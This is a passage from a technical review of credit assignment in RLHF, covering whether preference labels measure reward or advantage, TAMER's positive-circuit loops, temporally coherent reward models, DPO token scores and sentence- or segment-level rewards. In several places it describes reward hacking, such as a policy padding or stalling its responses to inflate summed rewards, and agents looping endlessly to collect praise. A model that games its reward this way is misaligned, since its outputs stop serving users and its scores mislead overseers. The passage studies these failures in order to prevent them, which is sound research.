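This is the ordinary one-step error for a value model that predicts $V + \Phi$. If the value model starts near 0, using RED is therefore equivalent to using the reward model's prefix scores as the initial value predictions. That is close to copying the reward model's weights into the value model, which caused the collapse that Yuan and colleagues found. RED could give early tokens too much credit until the value model learned to cancel the error. Pretraining the value model on the shaped returns before the first policy update should also help here.

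Two simple control runs would show whether a division is worth keeping. One keeps the terminal reward and sets λ to 1, which removes the fading without dividing the score. The other splits the score evenly, which makes the reward dense without adding information about individual tokens. If ABC or SCAR does no better than these two under a judge not used in training, its way of dividing the score has not helped.

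## Deciding whether preference labels measure reward or advantage

Summing scores or passing them back to earlier steps is correct only if the scores are rewards for what has already happened. People who judge part of a response, or one reply in a longer conversation, may instead judge how promising it looks. Their labels then already include what they expect to come later, and summing the labels counts it again.

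Suppose a rater sees the response about 91 one chunk at a time. With the averages from the first section, the rater's labels could measure any of these:

| Chunk | Reward | Promise | Change in promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| "91 is" | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| "not prime" | 0 | 0.9 | +0.4 |
| "it equals" | 0 | 0.8 | −0.1 |
| "7 × 13" | 1.0 | 1.0 | +0.2 |
| Sum | 1.0 | 3.2 | +0.5 |

If the labels measure reward, each chunk's credit must include the rewards that come after it, because otherwise "not prime" gets no credit. If they measure how promising the response is so far, they are values, and summing them counts the same correct answer several times. A policy could raise that sum by stalling, since each "let me check that" after "not prime" would add another 0.9. If they measure how much each chunk changes that promise, they are advantages, which already credit the right chunk. Summing advantages adds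 noise but no bias, because the later ones average zero under the policy they were measured on.

### Two models of a comparison

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained simulated robots and Atari players from comparisons of video clips one to two seconds long. Their reward model gives every step a reward, and the predicted preference depends on the difference between the two sums:

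$$P(1 \succ 2) = \sigma\Big(\sum_t r^{(1)}_t - \sum_t r^{(2)}_t\Big)$$

This is called the partial-return model because a clip's sum is only part of the full return. If each clip is a whole response with one score, the formula becomes the Bradley-Terry model from the first section.

With 700 human comparisons per task, Christiano and colleagues' method nearly matched training on the true reward in eight robotics tasks. With 1,400 labels from a program that compared true rewards, it did slightly better than training on the true reward. They suggest this may be because the learned reward also credited behavior that usually comes before a high reward.

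Human labels sometimes helped in a similar way. In the racing game *Enduro*, an agent that explores at random rarely passes another car, but labelers tended to favor any progress toward passing one. The agent trained on their labels beat a standard algorithm trained on the game's own score. Christiano and colleagues describe this as reward shaping, though the result comes from a single run with human labels. Labelers who favor progress toward passing a car are also partly judging what will happen later.

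Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, propose that people compare how far each segment falls short of the best possible decisions. They call this shortfall regret. When actions have certain consequences, as in text, the regret of a segment from state $s_0$ to state $s_k$ is

$$\text{regret} = V^*(s_0) - \Big(\sum_t r_t + V^*(s_k)\Big) = -\sum_t A^*_t$$

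$V^*$ is the return of the best possible policy, and $A^*$ is the advantage measured against that policy instead of the current one. $A^*$ is never above 0, because no action beats the best one. The regret model uses the same formula for preferences as the partial-return model, but sums $A^*$ instead of rewards.

One of their examples compares two clips of a fast car. In the first, the car is heading for a brick wall but has not hit it when the clip ends. In the second, it escapes a likely crash with a scrape. Because the scrape incurs a penalty, the partial-return model predicts that people will prefer the first clip, while the regret model predicts that they will prefer the second.

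The two models' predictions differ in the same way for unfinished text. If the only reward comes at the end, "91 is not prime" and "91 is prime" both have a summed reward of 0 so far, so the partial-return model predicts that 50% of raters prefer the first. If the best continuation of the first scores 1.0 and the best continuation of the second scores 0, the regret model predicts that 73% do.

The reward and regret models of preference make the same predictions for two finished responses to the same prompt if the conversation ends there. Both responses start from the same state and nothing follows either of them, so their regrets differ by the same amount as their rewards.

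### Evidence from human labels

Knox and colleagues tested the two models on a game in which a van crosses a grid. The van earns $50 for reaching its destination, loses $50 for hitting a sheep, and usually loses $1 or $2 per move. Participants learned these amounts and practiced driving before comparing short stretches of route. The final data set had 1,812 labels from 50 people.

The researchers knew the true rewards, so they could compute the summed reward and the regret of every segment. On held-out labels, the regret model had a loss of 0.57 and the partial-return model 0.62, compared with 0.69 for guessing. These losses correspond to typical probabilities of 57%, 54% and 50% for the label a person actually gave. The regret model therefore fits better, but neither model predicts single labels well. Among pairs with the same difference in summed reward, people still tended to prefer the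 segment that improved the van's position more.

Reward functions learned under either model led to nearly optimal driving with about 180 labels or more. With 18 to 90 labels, the regret model succeeded more often. The partial-return model did worse than random driving without a second round of labels, collected specifically to help it.

The experiment shows that people look ahead when they know the game and its rewards. Raters of chat responses have no explicit rewards to consult and may find it much harder to judge what the best continuation would be.

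Both models also assume that a judgement is a sum over steps. *Beyond Simple Sum of Delayed Rewards* (Tang, Cai and colleagues, 2024) cites psychological research by Daniel Kahneman and others showing that people give disproportionate weight to remarkable moments in an experience, and Gary Klein's work on firefighters, pilots and emergency medical staff, who concentrate on a few critical cues. If raters judge a response by its worst error, a second equally bad error doesn't lower their rating, but it does lower a sum of step rewards, so no fixed reward per error can match their ratings of both one-error and two-error responses.

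Tang and colleagues built a reward model that learns a weight for each step from the whole sequence. It beat earlier methods on simulated control tasks, including some where the largest step rewards dominated the score. Those scores came from formulas, so the experiments show that a network can learn such judgements, but not how often people make them.

### The constant that comparisons leave open

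As with whole-response scores, adding the same constant to every step reward doesn't change the predicted preference between two segments of equal length. Knox and colleagues prove that such comparisons cannot determine the constant, and that the constant can change which policy is best when episodes vary in length.

Suppose a reward model trained on equally long segments has a stray +0.01 per token:

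| Response | Correct total | Total with +0.01 per token |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer, 100 tokens | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Wrong answer, 600 tokens | 0 | 6.0 |

The 500 extra tokens add 5 points, five times the difference between a right and a wrong answer. A stray −0.01 per token would instead favor shorter responses. A correct 200-token response would total −1.0, while an empty one would get 0.

The problem doesn't arise with one final score per response, because a constant then adds the same amount to every response, whatever its length.

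Christiano and colleagues shifted their learned rewards to average zero because the comparisons did not determine the rewards' overall level. This only replaces one arbitrary constant with another. If the text used to compute the shift is mostly poor, harmless filler is above average and gets a positive reward. Their experiments avoided this problem because they had removed all variable-length episodes, for the separate reason that the timing of an episode's end can reveal the task.

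Comparing whole responses of different lengths is a better safeguard. For the two responses in the table, the shifted rewards would predict a 98% preference for the wrong answer, so labels that favor it less often would lower the fitted constant. But if raters like long responses for their own sake, the fitted rewards will reflect that preference. One can also pad every finished response with empty steps whose reward is fixed at 0, and include some of these steps in the compared segments.

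### Loops in live human feedback

Researchers faced a similar problem earlier, when people trained agents with live feedback. In TAMER, introduced by W. Bradley Knox and Peter Stone in 2009, a person watches an agent and presses one key to approve and another to disapprove. The software spreads each signal over the last few actions, to allow for the person's reaction time, and trains a model to predict the feedback for any action. The agent then takes the action with the highest predicted feedback without considering what happens later, which amounts to a discount factor of 0.

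Knox and Stone, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, tested agents that treat predicted feedback as ordinary reward and add up the feedback they expect in the future. They used feedback models from 19 trainers on a task in which a car must rock back and forth between two hills to reach the top of one. All 19 models led to the worst possible performance with a discount factor of 1, and 18 did with 0.99. The researchers watched five agents at a discount factor of 1, and all five repeated the same movements without reaching the goal. On average, agents collected more predicted feedback this way than short-sighted agents did.

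This happens because people praise more than they punish. In earlier experiments, 45 of 46 trainers gave more positive than negative feedback. If a loop of actions yields an average reward of 0.5 per step, its value with a discount factor of 0.99 is 50, and reaching the goal ends that stream of reward. Knox and Stone call this the positive circuits problem.

Those 19 trainers had taught short-sighted agents and may have adapted their feedback to them. So in a second experiment, 42 people trained agents that already used the discount factor being tested. Success still fell as the discount factor rose, and 35 of the 42 feedback models contained at least one loop in which the feedback added up to a positive total.

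The loops could come from feedback that already accounts for future consequences, or from too much praise in a task that ends. A follow-up, *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* (Knox and Stone, 2014), points to the second cause. Knox and Stone moved the agent back to the start when it reached the goal and let rewards continue to accumulate. Agents then generally performed well at every discount factor below 1, including 0.99. Positive feedback still caused problems for agents that mostly updated their value estimates near their current position. A chat response always ends, so positive step rewards give a policy the same incentive to delay the ending.

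Short-sighted learning avoids the loops, but *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) points out that it leaves the user to solve the credit assignment problem. It also fails if people reward only immediate results. In a grid-world experiment in *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (2021), TAMER did poorly with plain reward feedback, while two methods that account for later rewards succeeded. A later section covers approval that deliberately includes foresight.

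### An advantage used as a reward

Most preference-based training fits the partial-return model, however the raters made their choices. In *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) analyze what happens if the labels actually follow regret. The training loss is the same, but the learned function then estimates $A^*$, and the next stage of training sums those estimates as if they were rewards.

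Using an exact $A^*$ as the reward does no harm. The best action in every state gets 0 and all others get less, so a policy earns the highest possible total, 0, by always choosing the best action. Summing $A^*$ is equivalent to potential-based shaping with $V^*$ as the potential. It can also speed up learning, because the immediate reward identifies the best action.

Errors in a learned advantage estimate add up. If the best action in some state gets +0.01 instead of 0, a policy that keeps returning to that state earns 0.01 each time. Knox and colleagues ran 1,080 tests in 90 small grid worlds, comparing a policy that summed the estimates with one that took the action with the highest estimate. Performance differed in only 75 tests. In 73 of them, the sign of the total estimate around the best loop predicted which policy did better. A positive total kept the summing policy from ever finishing,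 and a negative total made it finish even when it should not have.

Text never returns to an earlier state, but a filler phrase that the policy can repeat has the same effect as a loop. Including empty steps after the end of an episode moved the highest advantage estimate in each state closer to 0, but not all the way to 0.

The same paper applies the argument to RLHF for language models, without running experiments on them. It treats each reply in a conversation as one action. InstructGPT and similar systems chose each reply to maximize its own score and ignored later turns. The code is the same whether that score is interpreted as a reward or an optimal advantage. If it is a reward, ignoring later turns is hard to justify, because a good reply can lead to higher rewards later. If it is an optimal advantage, choosing the reply with the highest score is correct, because the score already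 accounts for later turns.

For a single reply, the earlier sections hold whether preference labels measure reward or advantage. The rater judged the reply's tokens together as one action, so training can pass the final score back to them in either case. The distinction matters when training adds scores from separate turns or when people label parts of a response.

One way to avoid the question is to treat the labels as advantages from the start. In maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, which adds a bonus for keeping the policy's choices random, the optimal advantage equals the log-probability of the action under the best policy, multiplied by a constant α. *Contrastive Preference Learning* (2023) puts this into the regret model. Without discounting, the formula is

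$$P(1 \succ 2) = \sigma\Big(\alpha\sum_t \log\pi_\theta(a^{(1)}_t \mid s^{(1)}_t) - \alpha\sum_t \log\pi_\theta(a^{(2)}_t \mid s^{(2)}_t)\Big)$$

Supervised learning can then fit the policy directly to the comparisons, without a reward model or any score to pass back. No stray constant can enter, because the probabilities of all actions must add up to one. The next section discusses direct preference optimization (DPO), a related method that can be read as learning a value function.

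This approach is still in use. *PAWS* (2026) trains an advantage function on segment comparisons and uses it to weight whole segments in the policy update. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) applies regret to language models, arguing that raters compare a response with better ones they imagine.

### How to tell which interpretation fits

The test in the van game needs known rewards, but a team can run a similar test on tasks with checkable answers. The team can take pairs of unfinished solutions to the same problem, estimate each one's chance of success from rollouts, and ask raters which they prefer. Neither solution has earned any reward yet, so labels that follow reward should split about evenly. If raters consistently prefer the solution with the higher estimated chance of success, their labels reflect expected future reward.

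A second set of pairs separates promise from advantage. For example, one step raises the chance of success from 0.2 to 0.5, and the other lowers it from 0.9 to 0.8. Raters who judge promise will prefer the second step because it ends in a better position, while raters who judge advantage will prefer the first because it improves the position. The steps in each pair should differ by wide margins, because rollouts measure the current policy's chance of success, while raters may imagine a better writer finishing the text.

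With enough labels, one can also fit a scale factor for each interpretation and compare their losses on held-out comparisons, as Knox and colleagues did. Simulated labels can't show which interpretation is right for human labels, because they follow whatever formula generated them. For example, *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) avoids the partial-return model for its simulated labels on the grounds that regret fits human data better.

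A team still collecting labels can influence what those labels measure. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tried three ways to make people follow a chosen preference model in tasks with a sequence of decisions. Showing people the computed regret or summed reward of each segment worked well, but it requires knowing the reward function. Training people to follow one model also worked well in the task they trained on. In a follow-up experiment, people who had to apply that training to a new task followed neither model, perhaps because they were tired. Changing only the wording of the question had a significant effect for some models and settings but not for others, so a new question needs testing before a team relies on it.

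## Training a reward model to score unfinished responses

Several of the methods above need a score for unfinished text. RED rewards each token with the change in that score, and many PPO setups initialize the value model with the reward model's weights. An ordinary reward model suits neither purpose because its training doesn't tie its scores before the last token to the quality of the text.

*Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (Nikulkov, 2026) found that ordinary reward models score unfinished responses unreliably. The study trained seven open language models, with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, as reward models using a public set of about 80,000 preference pairs, a tenth of which it kept for testing. Given complete responses, the models picked the preferred one 84% to 94% of the time. Given only the first half of each response, five of the seven were right 48% to 52% of the time,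 no better than guessing, and the two largest reached 60%. The scores also jumped from token to token. For Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, the average squared change was 9.2, or a typical jump of about 3 points. If two complete responses differed by that much, the model would give a 95% probability that the higher-scoring one is preferred.

Training a policy on such scores can make it worse. *Segmenting Text and Learning Their Rewards for Improved RLHF in Language Model* (Yin, Yang et al., 2025) used an ordinary reward model to give PPO a reward for each phrase. The policy's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 fell from 18.9% before reinforcement learning to 14.4%, and its responses became less than half as long. Adding up the scores may have caused part of the decline. An ordinary reward model's output after a phrase covers all the text so far, so summing these outputs repeats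 the double counting described in the previous section.

Taking differences avoids the double counting, but the results were still poor. In *Sentence-level Reward Model can Generalize Better for Aligning LLM from Human Preference*, Qiu, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a policy on their own sentence-level reward model and compared it with several others. It won 79.1% of comparisons with the starting model and 76.5% with a policy trained on the differences between an ordinary reward model's prefix scores, so training on those differences apparently helped very little. The sentence-level policy won only 58.5% of comparisons with a policy trained on the ordinary model's final score.

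RED uses the same kind of differences but did not show this damage. One likely reason is that RED's main experiments used PPO, whose value model can learn to cancel errors in the prefix scores. Qiu and colleagues used a form of REINFORCE++, which has no value model. Without one, the return from a sentence is the final score minus the prefix score at the start of that sentence, so noise in the prefix score goes directly into the credit.

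### Making every score a forecast

Nikulkov's remedy, temporally coherent reward modeling (TCRM), trains the score at each token to equal the final score one should expect given the text so far:

$$R(x, y_{\le t}) = \mathbb{E}\left[R(x,y) \mid x, y_{\le t}\right]$$

This is the definition of value from the first section, with one difference, discussed below, in who completes the response. The network and the preference data stay the same. TCRM only adds two terms to the Bradley-Terry loss, computed on both responses in each pair:

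$$L_{\text{ahead}} = \sum_t \big(R(x,y_{\le t}) - \text{sg}[R(x,y)]\big)^2, \qquad L_{\text{smooth}} = \sum_t \big(R(x,y_{\le t-1}) - \text{sg}[R(x,y_{\le t})]\big)^2$$

The first, lookahead consistency, pulls every score toward the final score, and the second, smoothness, pulls every score toward the next one. The marker sg (stop-gradient) means that training treats the number in brackets as a fixed target. Earlier scores therefore move toward later ones, and the final score still depends mainly on the preference labels. The main experiments used a weight of 0.1 for smoothness and 0.01 for lookahead consistency.

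The lookahead term leads to an expectation for the same reason as a value model's loss: the best single guess under squared error is the mean. Suppose three out of four responses that reach "91 is not prime, it equals" continue with "7 × 13" and score 1.0, while the fourth continues with "3 × 31" and scores 0.2. The mean is 0.8. A score of 0.8 at that point has an average squared error of 0.12, compared with 0.16 for a score of 1.0. In general, for a guess $f$ at a given prefix,

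$$\mathbb{E}\big[(R-f)^2\big] = \text{Var}(R) + \big(\mathbb{E}[R]-f\big)^2$$

The variance doesn't depend on the guess, so the error is smallest when $f$ equals the expected score.

The smoothness term gives the same answer one step at a time. At the second-to-last token, the best score is the mean of the possible final scores. One token earlier, it is the mean of those means, which is again the expected final score, and so on back to the prompt. This works only if training holds the next score fixed while adjusting the current one. If training could move both, the best score would lie halfway between the previous score and the expected next one. With 0.5 before "not prime" and an expected 0.9 afterwards, the score after "not prime" would be 0.7 instead of 0.9, and the chunk would lose half its credit.

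Lookahead consistency and smoothness are the two standard ways of training a value model. When the only reward comes at the end, the return from every token is the final score, so lookahead consistency is Monte Carlo learning, the λ = 1 target from the section on value models. Smoothness is temporal-difference learning with λ = 0. TCRM mixes the two, much as an intermediate λ does, but learns the final score from preferences at the same time.

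Either term can also work alone, but the two need very different weights. Smoothness, which passes information back one token per step, raised accuracy on half-responses from 53% to only 61% with a weight of 0.1. A weight of 3 raised it to 82% and lowered accuracy on complete responses by about one point. Lookahead with a weight of 0.01 raised accuracy on half-responses to 78% without lowering it on complete responses, but a weight of 1 cut accuracy on complete responses from 93% to 73%.

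Most prefixes occur only once in the data, so the network can learn a prefix's expected final score only by generalizing across similar prefixes whose responses end differently. For a single response, both added terms are lowest when every token gets the final score. Li and colleagues found the same pressure toward flat predictions in PPO's value models.

### How good the forecasts are

TCRM made the first half of a response far more informative. The table also includes TC-λ, which pulls each score toward a weighted mix of later scores. Maystre and colleagues (2025) developed it for text classification, and Nikulkov adapted it to preference data.

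| Base model | Ordinary, complete | TCRM, complete | Ordinary, half | TC-λ, half | TCRM, half |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 83.9 | 84.2 | 48.0 | 52.6 | 63.5 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 86.5 | 86.5 | 52.3 | 54.9 | 57.6 |
| Qwen3 4B | 90.3 | 89.7 | 50.4 | 64.5 | 78.1 |
| Qwen3 8B | 90.3 | 90.4 | 52.0 | 62.0 | 74.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 92.6 | 92.5 | 51.1 | 71.7 | 84.7 |
| Qwen3 14B | 93.2 | 93.6 | 60.1 | 86.3 | 88.7 |
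| Qwen3 32B | 93.5 | 93.6 | 60.1 | – | 88.9 |

Accuracy on complete responses hardly changed. On RewardBench 2, a broader test of complete responses, TCRM scored six points above the ordinary model at Qwen3 8B, one point below at 14B and one point above at 32B.

The smallest models gained much less on half-responses, but size may not be the only reason. The 14B and 32B models trained with smaller batches than the others, so they probably made about twice as many updates. All three kinds of model improved at 14B, including the ordinary one.

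Accuracy also depends on the training data. With Llama 3.1 8B trained and tested on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, TCRM reached 66% on half-responses and 73% on complete ones. A model trained on UltraFeedback instead did little better than chance on the Anthropic data, scoring 55% and 57%. A team should therefore test prefix accuracy on its own data before relying on the scores.

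Choosing the better half shows that a score is useful, but not that it changes at the right token. Nikulkov gives examples in which it does. In one, a list of Fibonacci numbers contained 10 instead of 8, and the score dropped sharply at the error, then partly recovered as correct numbers followed. ProcessBench is a broader test in which a model has to find the first wrong step in solutions to math problems. Its F1 score combines accuracy on flawed solutions with accuracy on correct ones.

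An 8-billion-parameter TCRM, trained on math solutions labeled only by their final answers, had an average F1 of 44.9, compared with 24.7 for the attention weights used in ABC. A process reward model trained on step labels scored 78.3 with 72 billion parameters and 73.5 with 7 billion, so most of its lead over the TCRM does not come from size. Step labels do not guarantee a good result, since several older models trained on them scored between 27 and 42. The general-purpose TCRM, trained on ordinary preference data, scored only 23.7.

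The scores are not exact expectations. If they were, the remaining error would be uncorrelated with the current score, but Nikulkov found a positive correlation. Prefixes with high scores tended to end even higher, and prefixes with low scores tended to end even lower. The scores are therefore not extreme enough, which is expected because two loss terms penalize movement. The score also often jumps at the end-of-sequence token, since a response can still go wrong until it ends. If training uses score differences as rewards, the model is credited with that jump for ending its response.

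### Who writes the continuation

The main limit of TCRM is that it forecasts scores for responses finished by whoever wrote the training data, while PPO needs values for responses finished by the current policy.

Suppose the writers in the dataset follow "it equals" with the right factors 95% of the time, and the policy does so 75% of the time. The expected score is 0.96 for the writers and 0.8 for the policy. If the forecast before "it equals" is the correct 0.9, the change in score gives the chunk a credit of +0.06, although its true advantage is −0.1. This error reverses the direction of the update. The size of the error will also change during training as the policy gets better or worse at finding factors.

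A forecast can rise because a phrase suggests which model wrote the response. If a strong model wrote many of the preferred responses and usually opened with "Let's check small primes", that opening predicts a high score. A weaker policy that copies the opening would get credit for it without gaining any of the strong model's skill. Nikulkov did not test for this, and the high accuracy on half-responses in the main dataset may partly reflect such clues.

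The harm from these errors depends on how training uses the score. As with any value model, the errors only add noise at λ = 1 but bias the credit at smaller λ. Summing the raw prefix scores as rewards is worse, because the policy can then raise its total reward by padding the response, a kind of reward hacking that the next section covers.

### One network for reward and value

Since a TCRM predicts the final score at every token, it can also serve as PPO's value model. Nikulkov tried three versions of this with Llama 3.1 8B as the policy and responses of up to 1,024 tokens. The first initialized an ordinary value model with the TCRM's weights. The second kept the TCRM frozen and used it as both the reward model and the value model. The third used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small set of weights added to the frozen network.

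| | Regular PPO | TCRM with LoRA | Frozen TCRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak memory per GPU, GB | 75.1 | 54.9 | 54.8 |
| Time per training step, seconds | 66.4 | 67.7 | 54.1 |

Both shared versions used 27% less memory, but only the frozen one also took less time, by 19% per step. The direct evidence of equal quality is for the LoRA version. Gemini 3 Pro compared pairs of responses to 1,000 prompts, seeing each pair in both orders, and preferred the TCRM policy in 33.7% of cases and the regular one in 34.3%. The rest were ties or depended on the order. For the frozen version, the evidence is that a separate reward model gave its policy a similar score, while the policy diverged 26% less from the reference model.

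All these runs used λ = 1. They show that a TCRM makes a good baseline even as the policy moves away from the training data, but they do not test whether the changes in its score from token to token are accurate enough to divide credit among tokens. A frozen TCRM may therefore not work with a lower λ.

If the KL penalty is part of each token's reward, the value model must also predict future penalties, which a reward model isn't trained to do. Nikulkov avoided this by putting the penalty in the policy's loss instead.

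A value model copied from an ordinary reward model needed 20 to 30 steps to become accurate, while the TCRM was accurate from the first step. Freezing the policy for 25 steps while an ordinary value model became accurate gave worse results than training both from the start. Yuan and colleagues found value pretraining essential, but they used λ = 0.95 for the policy. At λ = 1, an inaccurate value model does less harm, so the early policy updates are still worth making.

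### Reading token scores from a DPO model

Direct preference optimization (DPO) offers another way to score unfinished text. It trains a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model, but Rafailov and colleagues show that the trained model's token probabilities still contain token-level scores.

The derivation starts from the best policy $\pi^*$ when each token carries a KL penalty with coefficient β. This policy takes the reference model's probabilities and raises those of tokens that lead to high rewards:

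$$\pi^*(a_t \mid s_t) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t \mid s_t)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r_t + V^*(s_{t+1}) - V^*(s_t)}{\beta}\right)$$

$V^*$ is the return that the best policy expects, including its penalties. Taking logarithms gives

$$\beta \log\frac{\pi^*(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t \mid s_t)} = r_t + V^*(s_{t+1}) - V^*(s_t)$$

When the log ratios are summed over a whole response, the intermediate values cancel, leaving the response's score minus the prompt's value. Two responses to the same prompt share that prompt value, so the difference between their summed log ratios equals the difference between their scores. The Bradley-Terry model depends only on this difference, so DPO puts the sums into the Bradley-Terry loss and trains the policy directly.

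The log ratio of a single token is thus an advantage, measured against the best policy. The running total up to a token is how much the value has risen since the prompt, so a DPO model can act as a value function. Its values are more optimistic than TCRM's because they are calculated as if the best policy will write the rest of the response. Suppose the reference model follows "it equals" with the right factors 75% of the time, and β is 0.1. The average final score is 0.8, but $V^*$ is 0.97, because the best policy would almost always write the right factors. "7 × 13" then gets +0.03 and "3 × 31" gets −0.77. If the average were used as the value, they would get +0.2 and −0.6.

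These numbers hold for a perfectly trained model. In practice, the labels constrain only the total score of each whole response, and the way the network generalizes determines how that total is split among the tokens. Rafailov and colleagues also prove that any language model is optimal for some token-level reward, so the fact that a DPO model has token scores does not show that they are sensible.

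An implicit process reward model uses the same log ratio to score the steps of a solution without needing step labels. Nikulkov tested one version, ImplicitPRM, in its DPO form. On half-responses it was right 74% to 80% of the time, well ahead of TCRM for the two smallest models but behind it for the three most accurate ones. On complete responses it was 5.7 to 10.9 points less accurate than an ordinary reward model, and among the Qwen3 models this gap grew steadily with model size. ImplicitPRM's different training software and much lower learning rate may explain some of the gap. On ProcessBench it scored 43.2, close to TCRM's 44.9.

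Reinforced token optimization (RTO) gives such token scores to PPO. In *DPO Meets PPO*, Zhong, Shan and colleagues (2024) train a DPO model on the preference data, then use its log ratios as a reward for each token. They report that RTO beat ordinary PPO by 7.5 points on AlpacaEval 2 and 4.1 on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests. RTO matched PPO's performance with an eighth of the data and kept improving as data was added, while PPO leveled off early.

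Adding up exact log ratios is safe because the total for a response is its score minus a constant for the prompt. Each token also receives its own reward, so little of the reward fades as it propagates back to earlier tokens. But learned log ratios contain errors that add up over a long response, as with the learned advantages in the previous section. If an implicit model also ranks complete responses less accurately, as in Nikulkov's tests, RTO gains denser credit but a less accurate total. RTO's better benchmark results suggest that the benefit of denser credit can outweigh the loss of accuracy.

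The log ratios can also concentrate on very few tokens. In *ARCA*, Lafuente-Mercado (2026) trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on math with LoRA and weighted each token's credit by the size of its log ratio to the base model. The weights were as concentrated as if about 5% of the tokens had shared all the credit equally. Accuracy was 56.5%, compared with 62% when every token received equal credit. This was one run with a verifier, and the ratios came from the policy in training instead of a DPO model. Still, plotting the token rewards would be worthwhile before using RTO with a DPO model trained through LoRA.

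### Tokens, phrases or sentences

A reward model can score any unit of text, and the most direct way to train it is to have people judge that unit. In *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023) had people mark irrelevant or incorrect passages, and found that rewards learned from these marks improved RLHF. The marks show where the fault is, so nobody has to infer it from a score for the whole response. A mark on a false statement also applies to text already written, so it is closer to a reward than to a forecast of how the response will turn out. However, marking passages is laborious, and Nikulkov considers human marks impractical at the scale of current training. Nikulkov also notes that marks from a strong language model are only as good as that model's ability to find the exact passage.

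Without such labels, each unit of text has to be large enough for the reward model to evaluate. Yin and colleagues argue that tokens are often too small. Llama 3.1's vocabulary includes fragments such as "Brit" and "cod", whose contribution depends on what follows, but a reward model that processes text from left to right has to score them before it reaches the rest.

Their alternative is a segment of up to about twenty tokens. Tokens within a phrase are fairly easy to predict, but the start of a new phrase is harder, so a new segment begins wherever the fine-tuned model's next-token entropy exceeds a threshold. The reward model scores each segment, and the Bradley-Terry loss uses the average of these scores as the response's score. PPO then splits each segment's reward evenly among its tokens.

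The table shows results for a 3.8-billion-parameter model, Phi3-mini, after PPO with a reward model trained for each unit:

| Unit with its own reward | AlpacaEval 2.0, adjusted for length | Arena-Hard | Characters per response |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 18.9 | 25.1 | 1,473 |
| Whole response | 27.1 | 31.3 | 2,164 |
| Sentence | 25.6 | 32.8 | 2,626 |
| Segment | 31.1 | 34.0 | 2,257 |
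| Token | 27.8 | 27.2 | 1,940 |

Training with segment-level rewards also gave the highest scores on both benchmarks for two other starting models. With Llama 3 8B, for example, it gave a score of 25.1 on AlpacaEval, compared with 23.8 for token-level rewards and 21.2 for whole-response rewards. In one response that repeated the same sentences, the segment-level reward model gave the repetitions consistently low rewards.

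The gain depends heavily on how PPO normalizes the rewards. The reward model learns from an average over segments, so adding the same constant to every segment's reward again leaves the fit to the labels unchanged, here even when the responses differ in length. PPO maximizes the sum, so the policy receives that constant once per segment. Yin and colleagues subtract the mean reward expected at each relative position in a response and divide by the standard deviation there. Without any normalization, the AlpacaEval score fell from 31.1 to 19.6, barely above the starting model, so a badly chosen constant can lower the score more than the choice of unit raises it.

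People can judge sentences more easily than phrases, and Qiu and colleagues assign a reward to each sentence. This reward is the score for the text up to the end of the sentence minus the score for the text up to its start. If these rewards were added with equal weights, the intermediate scores would cancel, leaving only the final score minus the prompt's score, which is equivalent to an ordinary reward model. They therefore learn a weight for each sentence from how closely the text up to that point matches the complete response.

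On RewardBench, an earlier version of RewardBench 2, the sentence model was right 80.7% of the time, compared with 78.0% for a whole-response model and 76.4% for a token model. Most of the gain over the whole-response model came from reasoning questions, where accuracy rose from 81.8% to 88.9%. The advantage in policy training is less certain, because the 58.5% win rate against the policy trained on whole-response scores drops to 51.4%, close to a tie, after adjustment for length. RED's guarantee also no longer holds with the learned weights, since they depend on the finished response and the weighted differences don't cancel.

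Sentence-level rewards improved on whole-response rewards in one study and gave mixed results in the other, but the two studies used different methods. Yin and colleagues split responses at commas and colons as well as full stops, and scored each piece directly instead of taking differences between scores. The results depend on how a method defines and combines the rewards as much as on the length of text each reward covers.

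### Sentences first, then tokens

*S2T-RLHF* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, July 2026) combines two units and does not use prefix scores. It keeps an ordinary reward model fixed and divides its score for the finished response, as SCAR does. Chen, Zhu and colleagues argue that people form preferences about sentence-sized units, such as claims and refusals, and that dividing a noisy score more finely than that amplifies the noise.

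It first deletes single words from each sentence, up to three per sentence, and measures how the reward model's score changes. From these changes it estimates each sentence's influence, and a formula from bargaining theory turns the estimates into shares of the score. A small network trained alongside the policy then divides each sentence's share among its tokens. PPO uses the results only as limited adjustments to the whole response's advantage:

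$$A_t = A_{\text{response}}\left[(1-\mu) + \mu\,\text{clip}\!\left(\frac{w_t}{\bar w}\right)\right]$$

Here $w_t$ is the token's share, $\bar w$ is the average share, and $\mu$ is the strength of the adjustment. The clip keeps the ratio within fixed limits, and every token keeps the sign of the response's advantage. This prevents the reversal in the earlier two-token example, but a bad sentence in a good response still gets positive credit, as with ABC. The shares also depend on later text, so they can still bias the update.

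In tests with a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 policy and GPT-4o-mini as judge, S2T-RLHF won 56.8% of comparisons with ordinary PPO and lost 29.8%. It won 50.9% and lost 31.5% against ABC, and won 46.3% and lost 35.6% against SCAR. With a 9-billion-parameter Gemma policy and a larger reward model as judge, S2T-RLHF beat ordinary PPO on all five sets of prompts, but lost to ABC on two of them and to SCAR on one.

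The evidence for greater stability is weaker. Early in training, the PPO objective changed by an average of 0.0010 between checkpoints with S2T-RLHF, 0.0013 with sentence shares alone, 0.0062 with token shares alone and 0.0113 with ordinary PPO. But the reported spreads, from 0.013 to 0.034, are larger than any of the differences between these averages. In one run with a higher learning rate, the rewards of ABC and SCAR fell below zero and stayed there for much of training, while those of S2T-RLHF did not.

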